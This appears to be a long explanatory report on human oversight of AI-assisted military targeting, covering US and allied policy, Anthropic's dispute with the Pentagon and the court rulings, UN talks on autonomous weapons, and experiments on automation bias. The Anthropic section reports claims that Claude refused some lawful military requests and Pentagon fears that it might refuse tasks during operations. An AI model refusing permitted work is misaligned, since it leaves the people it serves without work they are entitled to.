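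A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

Congress could make the requirement law, so that a defence secretary could not change it alone. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is more specific than the directive about what this involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and intervene, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to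 log failures and near misses.

Investigators could use those records after a mistaken strike. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would oversee the testing faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The committee's draft is not binding unless Congress enacts it.

### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth told the same Senate committee in the spring of 2026, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. In the same CNN report, Lyngaas writes that US law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where AI may be used in the steps that lead to them.

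Both statements can be true, because Hegseth was talking about the last step and the law leaves the earlier ones largely open. A force could use software for all the earlier steps, and a human would still make the decision in Hegseth's sense. His assurance would hold whether the reviewer was careful or spent 20 seconds on each file.

The duties to verify targets and take precautions apply whatever tools a force uses, so a use of AI can be unlawful even where there is no explicit limit on it. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an inquiry into a mistaken strike would examine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system. A rule about where AI may be used would help before a strike, whereas such an inquiry comes only afterwards.

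The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine, as quoted in the Bloomberg report on NDTV, warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems" and that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for these dilemmas but does not provide any.

### Britain, NATO, Israel, China and Russia

British policy covers more software than Directive 3000.09 does. The Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including programs that only give advice. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks of what they build and refer serious ones to a higher level.

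Britain is about as flexible as the United States on the human role. A 2022 policy that the publication puts into practice requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits in advance. The ministry argued that constant supervision could needlessly handicap, for example, a warship defending itself against hypersonic missiles. That exception is sensible for missile defence, but the phrase doesn't specify what human involvement an attack on a farmhouse would require.

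NATO governments adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. These are political commitments with little detail. The alliance's ordinary targeting doctrine is more demanding for a planned strike, because every target goes to a validation board, whether a person or a program nominated it.

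Israel has not published a directive on AI in targeting. In statements in 2024, its army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who must independently examine each target and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own orders. As stated, this is stricter than the American directive because it requires an independent human check of every target. But the army has not released the orders, so outsiders can't read what counts as an independent examination. Soldiers have also given journalists very different accounts of how targets are checked.

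Neither China nor Russia has published anything as detailed as Directive 3000.09 about its internal procedures. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022 that stresses human responsibility, while Russian diplomats insist that each state should choose its own form of control. The lack of published detail is little evidence of whether Chinese and Russian officers check targets more or less carefully than American officers do.

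### Anthropic's two restrictions

Suppliers can also set rules by refusing to sell a product for some uses. The most important test of this so far involves Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The US military used Claude widely, and sources told CNN that it helped flag potential targets in the war with Iran.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. President Trump then tried to stop every federal agency from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes that label as a way to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries.

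Anthropic argued, mainly on technical grounds, that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task during an operation. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the Pentagon, says Claude had already refused some requests involving threat assessments and intercepted messages that described violence. Supporters of the government's position also argue that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the country fights within the law.

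Both sides have a good point, because a manufacturer usually knows its product's weaknesses better than the buyer, and a commander needs to know before a battle what the software will do. But if Claude is as unreliable as Anthropic believes, an autonomous weapon built on it should fail the tests in Directive 3000.09 even without the contractual ban. The ban would make a difference if the Pentagon tested badly, waived the senior review or weakened the directive. Anthropic had some reason to worry that the directive would be weakened, since the president ordered the rewrite a little over three months later.

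The Pentagon's point is a strong reason not to depend on Anthropic, but a weaker reason for the designation, which stops other contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply chain risk in two courts, under two different laws, with opposite results so far. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under a military procurement law was unlawful. That law defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model and concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising it (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

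On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one. The law in that case covers "any person" who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of a system, so the Pentagon did not have to prove bad intentions, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's might be noble. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared the company might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The court also rejected the claim that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

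Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. That is the more natural view of a limit that the buyer can read before signing. The majority's reading fits the statute's broad wording, but it gives suppliers a strong reason not to ask for limits at all.

The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and exclude it from contractors' work for the department, but it does not ban Claude across the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Neither court had to decide whether an autonomous weapon based on Claude would be lawful or safe.

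### What other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon has since tried to stop other suppliers from doing the same. Its AI strategy of January 2026 had already told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Under NSPM-11, agencies must also ensure that no company can block, disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

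OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon just after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. According to extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's but depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, the clause may forbid very little, and a revision of department policy could narrow it further.

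OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud and keep running its own safety systems, so the Pentagon could not install a model on a drone. This technical safeguard would make some autonomous weapons impractical whatever the contract allowed, but it would not stop a model in a data centre from ranking targets.

Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly accepted all lawful uses without comparable restrictions. Assaad and Dorsey note that Meta and Google had already quietly dropped long-standing commitments not to use their AI for weapons or surveillance. Most of these contracts remain confidential, so it is hard to tell whether a supplier obtained protections it has not announced.

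### Targets that a machine nominates

Anthropic's restriction on weapons would not have protected the farmhouse, even if the company had won its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic objected to weapons that attack without a human involved, but it did not forbid the Pentagon from using Claude to propose targets for a human to approve, which is close to how the military reportedly used it in Iran.

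Villar criticises the restriction because drawing the line at full autonomy suggests that a person's authorisation is the main safeguard, even when that person cannot judge the target. Villar also argues that the approval step helps armed forces win public acceptance for systems that would otherwise look much like autonomous weapons, because people assume that a human in the loop is taking care to spare civilians.

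The criticism is right about the gap but a little too harsh on the restriction. A ban on fully autonomous use addresses the case in which nobody can stop a mistaken attack, and it is fairly easy to state in a contract. A supplier cannot use a contract to make an officer think, and it cannot easily find out how long the officer looked at a classified file.

However, a supplier controls what the software shows. It could include the links to original footage and the records of refusals that a real check needs, and the Pentagon could demand these features when it buys the software. Unlike Anthropic's restrictions, these features would leave the military free to use the software for any lawful purpose, so the dispute over who may limit its use would not arise.

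## What governments have agreed at the United Nations

The closest governments have come to a common position on the human role is a text on autonomous weapons that 128 countries agreed in Geneva in September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It is not a treaty, and it barely covers software that only advises people. It is still good evidence of what governments accept, because the group that wrote it decides by consensus. A formal objection from any one country, including the United States, Russia, China or Israel, would have blocked it.

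### How the text came about

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. After some informal meetings, they assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

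In 2019 the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles do not specify how much the responsible person has to know or do.

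In 2023 the members asked the GGE for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant preparing the material for a treaty without deciding whether there would be one. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last afternoon he stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting run late without changing its official date. The group therefore officially adopted its final report on September 4, although the closed talks lasted until about three the next morning, according to OhmyNews (2026), a South Korean news site whose writer attended with a peace group. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

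### "Control and human judgement"

The *Rolling text* (2025), a December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The adopted text has "control and human judgement" instead, a change that delegates argued about for much of the final week.

The chair proposed the new wording because several delegations found the word "human" directly before "control" ambiguous, according to an automatic transcript of the September 1 meeting (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The US delegate welcomed the change, arguing that the group had never agreed on the term "human control" and that armed forces have built automated controls into weapons for decades. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the United States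 had already refused the term in March and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". Israel objected that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as a demand for continuous supervision.

Egypt warned that if control came first, a state might claim to comply by fitting a safety device to a machine. According to a separate United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Pakistan made the related argument that people set a weapon's area, time limit and target profile, so using the word "control" alone suggests that a machine could control itself. China also supported the old word order. Belgium recalled that even "human judgement and control" was a concession by countries that had wanted "meaningful human control". In a statement on the draft, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control".

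For most weapons, the order makes little practical difference. A timer that a person sets to switch a weapon off after an hour is a measure of control under either wording. The order would matter more if a state used one AI program to supervise another and called that control. Under the old wording, critics could have answered that the control had to be human. Now they have to rely on a sentence that the group added to the same paragraph.

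According to OhmyNews, which quotes a copy that circulated informally after the meeting, the added sentence says that "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary to ensure compliance" with IHL and "to implement such measures in practice", "regardless of how control is exercised".

The chair's first version had been weaker. It allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined that the use of the weapon would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this determination could replace control. A government that concluded in good faith that a weapon would behave lawfully could meet the requirement even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. The United States and Israel also disliked the clause because, in their view, the law does not require a specific determination of compliance for each use.

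Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do this with an air-defence system that has seconds to stop a missile, and Finland pointed out that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer stop it. Norway supported the proposal but read it less strictly, as requiring that people be able to act on a new judgement whenever the law requires them to make one.

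The adopted sentence leaves out the continuous capacity but keeps the requirement to act. A commander who concludes that a drone must stay within two kilometres of a front line has to make sure that someone sets the limit. If the commander concludes that the drone needs a means of recall because civilians may enter the area, it must have one. OhmyNews credits Ireland and Norway with getting the sentence in. The sentence also resembles the US delegate's September 1 suggestion that people must judge what the rules require and give effect to those judgements, which probably helped it stay in the text.

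### What the text lost on the way

The final negotiations removed much more. The table compares the December draft with the adopted text, as delegates and campaigners have described it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Text of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", with a requirement to judge which measures are necessary and carry them out |
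| Body of law | International law, in particular IHL | IHL only, or the law applicable in armed conflict (accounts differ) |
| Making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References deleted |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" for them | Reference deleted |
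| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent, but the July 2026 draft required them | Deleted |

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to states, including Russia and the United States, that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

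The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained on September 3 that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, and that "should" would have made existing obligations look optional. He preferred no paragraph to a misleading one, and left the matter to future negotiations. Seven countries, including Germany and Brazil, said on the record that they regretted the removal.

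The December draft did not require predictability or explainability. Both requirements had been added by August, when the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. On September 3 the chair tried to save them by offering clarifications for delegations that did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL, but they had been removed by September 5. The text retains provisions on responsibility and, by the chair's account, a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects, so OhmyNews goes too far in concluding that nobody can be held responsible if nobody can retrace what a weapon did. But a commander can understand roughly what a weapon will do in a valley without being able to find out why it struck one lorry rather than another. An investigator would need to find that out, and the text no longer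 requires that it be possible.

It is less clear how far the legal scope shrank. Human Rights Watch reports that the text now refers only to IHL. The chair, presenting the report to a preparatory meeting a week later, spoke of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States had proposed a similar phrase, taken from the CCW's preamble. Norway understood the US proposal to include human rights law where it applies during a conflict. If the chair's description is accurate, the scope shrank less than Human Rights Watch suggests. Under either description, the text does little to address possible police use of such weapons in peacetime.

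### "A specific group of targets"

The text covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The definition still applies if people have set the characteristics of the targets, for example by programming a weapon to attack any tank in a certain valley. It does not apply if the people who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack have determined "the specific target or specific group of targets", as when they aim a missile at one chosen bridge.

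Delegates also argued about the word order here. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets", which would have required people to pick out each member of the group. Pakistan feared that a state could describe everyone who matched a data profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, as one "specific group". A weapon that selected whom to attack from that group would then fall outside the definition. OhmyNews gives the example of farmers or aid workers in khaki carrying long tools, who could match such a profile.

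The disputed wording stayed, but according to a United Nations transcript, the chair read an understanding into the record before the adoption. Under this understanding, a specific group is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If people name only a category and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the system still falls within the definition. Norway had earlier given a similar example of a specific group, a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Being an enemy combatant, by contrast, does not make someone part of a specific group.

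That answers most of Pakistan's objection, and OhmyNews is too pessimistic when it concludes that the wording could allow indiscriminate killing. IHL also still prohibits indiscriminate attacks with weapons outside the definition. But the understanding is in the meeting's record, not in the paragraph itself, so a government that wants the looser reading can still argue for it from the paragraph's wording.

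Brazil raised a further problem that the chair's statement does not settle. A planner might pick one lorry on Monday and send a weapon to look for it all week, without knowing whether it will be parked beside a school on Thursday. Brazil wanted the exclusion to depend on the circumstances of the attack as well as the identity of the target. China replied to an early version of this idea that some weapons have gone off passively since the First World War, so no operator fixes the exact moment. Israel asked the chair to delete a reference to the moment of engagement. Its delegate argued that once the personnel have determined the target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". Israel was still considering British and American alternatives about the circumstances or timing of the attack.

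### The argument over a treaty

The United States argues that customary law contains no rule on human control. IHL already governs attacks with any weapon, so in its view "control" and "judgement" can only describe ways of obeying existing rules, not a separate standard that a weapon could fail. It nevertheless accepts that three measures are always necessary: a responsible human chain of command, an assessment of the attack's expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It regards other measures, such as the ability to intervene after launch, as necessary only where feasible.

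Turkey, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, qualified its consent more than any other state. Its delegate said on the last day that the text creates no legal obligations and does not show what customary law requires, and that words such as "must" only repeat duties each state already has. Turkey also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions and that these weapons may reduce harm. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose the form of that control.

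Despite their dispute, the ICRC and the United States agree in part. The ICRC told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. It says people must control the weapon's effects in a particular attack, because existing rules require them to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. But it wants the measures in the text to be mandatory, while Australia, Canada and Israel regard them as examples from which states may choose.

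The ICRC also wants two rules that go beyond existing law. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon could reliably spare the wounded and those who surrender. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A warship is always a military objective, whereas a bus may be one only while it carries troops. The December draft included a looser version of the second rule, which limited targets to "military objects", but later drafts dropped it. The September text contains neither of the ICRC's proposals.

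These proposals are the best argument for a treaty. A ban on machines that select people for attack would change what armies may build, and governments can't get that ban by interpreting the existing rules more carefully. The American objection that a treaty is unnecessary would have some merit if the treaty merely repeated IHL.

Support for negotiations was growing as the talks ended. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate a binding treaty, 66 of them CCW members. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the convention's membership. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues left open after the last week of talks, and that without common rules each government would develop its own interpretation of the law. But the CCW works by consensus,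 so a majority cannot start negotiations if other members object.

### The November mandate

At their Review Conference in November 2026, the CCW's members gave themselves two years to draw up an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

The new mandate goes further than the old one because it requires the group to produce an instrument, not just a list of what one might contain. It is still less than Austria and the ICRC asked for. The two years could end in a protocol that binds the states that join it or in a non-binding political declaration. Turkey and Russia can take part while still maintaining that no treaty should follow.

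A committee of the UN General Assembly had also voted on autonomous weapons before the conference. The Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution there as they can in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). But its resolutions do not bind governments, and a treaty negotiated outside the CCW would bind only the states that joined it. Campaigners who want rules quickly may therefore prefer to work outside the CCW, while those who want rules that cover the main military powers may prefer to stay within it.

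### Software that only advises

The GGE's text would not have protected the people in the farmhouse, because it applies only to systems that meet the group's definition. An officer who presses "approve" has, at least on paper, determined the specific target, so the software, the officer and the missile together fall outside that definition. If the army removed the officer and let the software send the coordinates straight to a drone, the same equipment could fall inside it, because the definition covers weapons and other components that work together.

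Israel's argument about the critical judgement assumes that a person has already chosen the target, and does not address how they made that choice. A critic could reply that, in the chair's words, the personnel must "themselves" have determined the targets, and that an officer who confirms a score in 20 seconds has done little to determine the target. But the chair was settling a different question, and governments would probably resist a reading that classified systems using their approval procedures as autonomous weapons.

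The delegates hardly discussed decision support. Turkey mentioned it on September 1, but only to welcome the flexibility that "indirect" control would give to systems that rely on decision support. A lunchtime side event that day was partly about military AI beyond weapons.

Parts of the drafts would suit advisory software. The December version called for measures against automation bias, understandable interfaces, realistic testing and training in a system's limits. These all concern what the person at the screen can know, and an officer using Maven needs them as much as someone launching a drone does. Other parts, such as time limits and self-destruct mechanisms, would make little sense for a program that produces a list.

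Governments discussed military AI more broadly in separate UN exchanges in June 2026. Those exchanges could cover decision support as well as weapons, but they made no rules for either. The specific proposals come mainly from campaign groups. Human Rights Watch wants legal reviews and limits on data. The group Article 36 wants a halt to AI-based target recommendations until new rules require disclosure and stop software from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

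The Geneva record suggests that states would strongly resist disclosure. States that would not keep the word "traceability" in a non-binding text are unlikely to publish how they find targets. Turkey stated on the record that the text must not require anyone to share source code or training data. Article 36's demand is narrower, since a government could, without revealing any code, report which functions it automates and how many civilians died.

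The wording of the "primary basis" rule would let an officer glance at one photograph after reading the software's recommendation and claim that the photograph was the primary basis. A rule modelled on the sentence from September, requiring people to judge which checks a nominated target needs and to carry them out, would be harder to evade. The officer would have to show that someone had decided what it would take to confirm that the target was a drone workshop, and had done it. Governments have already accepted such a sentence for weapons that choose their own targets, so they would find it awkward to reject it for software whose main safeguard, they say, is the human who decides.

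## Experiments and surveys on human judgement with machine advice

When governments defend AI-assisted targeting by saying that a human makes the decision, they assume that this person will notice when the software is wrong. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s on students, cadets, doctors and online volunteers.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, software labels a farmhouse a drone workshop, and an officer approves the attack although the footage shows people buying eggs there. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not report it. Software that marks protected sites leaves out a clinic that opened last month, say, and nobody notices the red cross on its roof.

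People can also reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. This error can kill civilians too, for instance if an officer dismisses a correct warning that a family has just entered the target building.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these errors, adopts a definition of ideal reliance in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An army can't measure this by counting approvals, because an officer who accepts 90 per cent of nominations may have rejected exactly the incorrect ones or a random tenth. Finding out requires knowing which nominations were correct, which is easy in a laboratory but often impossible in a war.

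### Students in a flight simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it to the industry as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment of the same design. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The researchers told this half that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

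The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map on the same screen contradicted. Students with the aid followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for the others, because the aid was usually right. An army could truthfully report a similar improvement from its targeting software while its analysts caught only a third of the software's wrong nominations. If the human is there as a safeguard, the result that matters is how well people perform when the machine fails.

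Students who thought the aid was less reliable made fewer errors. Suspicion may have made them check more, or they may have noticed more failures because they checked more. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) studied the question with a military task and a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. This pattern is like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with slight knowledge of a subject overrate their understanding of it. The evidence about experts is thin, though, because only 25 participants answered both of the survey's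 factual questions about AI correctly.

In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample of similar age who had been to university. Each participant saw ten aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and gave a first answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

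In the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled participants. The researchers' statistical model estimates that, when the advice was wrong, cadets switched in 8.3 per cent of trials and the public in 18.2 per cent.

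Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and they count 516. Their count seems to include trials in which a cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who sensibly kept a correct answer was recorded as rejecting good advice. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's first answer.

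The difference in automation bias is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain it, though they say they cannot prove this. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the groups also differed in nationality and in the year they took part.

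Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. The description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response suggests that targeting software should show officers its test record next to its score. However, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were trusting a meaningless label. An army that overstates its testing could therefore mislead its most careful officers.

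### Decisions with nothing left to check

Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had far less information than the cadets, who could recall the aircraft and compare it with a guide. They saw eight images in quick succession, each for 0.65 seconds and each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

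In the laboratory, 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. Among 423 online participants, the figure was 67.3 per cent. Accuracy in the laboratory fell from 72.1 per cent before the advice to 53.8 per cent in the cases where the robot disagreed, and online it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Whether the robot looked human made little difference. Online participants reversed their identification in 67.9 per cent of cases when a talking humanoid disagreed and in 65.1 per cent when the machine only displayed text.

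Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. That is a little unfair to the participants, who could not look at the images again and never learned whether the robot had been right. Those who changed their minds had been less sure to begin with, and accepting a second opinion about a half-remembered image is not foolish. The result applies best to an officer who sees only the system's own file, like the hurried reviewer in the earlier calculation.

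### Professionals and language models

Experiments with doctors are a harder test, because doctors have spent years learning the task and can examine the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

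| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The ratings were categories on a standard scale, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer. The result is still worrying for anyone who expects trained image analysts to resist wrong suggestions.

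Other professions show the same pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis task in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants on teaching decisions. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 75.5 per cent.

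There is less evidence on advice from language models, which suppliers now offer for writing targeting briefings. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. People might trust advice written in fluent prose more than a bare score, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

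AI advice may also make people less willing to admit doubt. This matters for targeting because attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants could decline to answer. They did so about 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7 per cent, though it made them more willing to override the AI. If an officer's screen offers only "approve" and "reject", adding a button that sends the file back for more evidence would at least make doubt easy to express.

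*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people on detecting undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert, but their detection with it did not get worse when they were tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who asks a tired officer "are you sure?" may therefore learn very little from the answer.

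### Advice about whose lives to risk

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied a choice with no correct answer, unlike the tasks above. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers.

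After the cadets had chosen, the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, including 49 per cent of those advised by the robot and 48 per cent of those advised by the human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting the civilians even though more soldiers would die. Of the 30 cadets, 28 changed again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

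Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group that reconsidered without advice, so some of these changes may have been second thoughts or attempts to please the researchers. But the result supports Woodcock's objection to software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. Cadets who had just made a moral choice changed it when an adviser suggested another, and then often changed it again. Human advisers have the same influence, but each reaches only the officers in one headquarters, while a single program could push every officer who uses it in the same direction.

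### Which remedies worked

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several simple remedies on 144 students in the same simulator. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong directives. Neither ordering students to verify every directive nor displaying the word "Verify" on the screen reliably reduced this number. Teaching them about errors of commission and omission, and how to avoid them, reduced it to 2.59. None of the measures reduced errors of omission.

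Adding a second person did not help either in Skitka's experiment. The test was not entirely fair, because the pairs shared one screen and the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve. Still, the result gives armies that treat another signature as a safeguard no reason to expect much from two officers looking at the same file together. The EU's rule for face matches, which requires two people to confirm a match separately, might work better.

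*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of machine advice reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For the officer reviewing the farmhouse, a link to the ten seconds of footage in which somebody unloads a propeller would make checking easier, but a sentence saying that the building "shows signs of workshop activity" would not.

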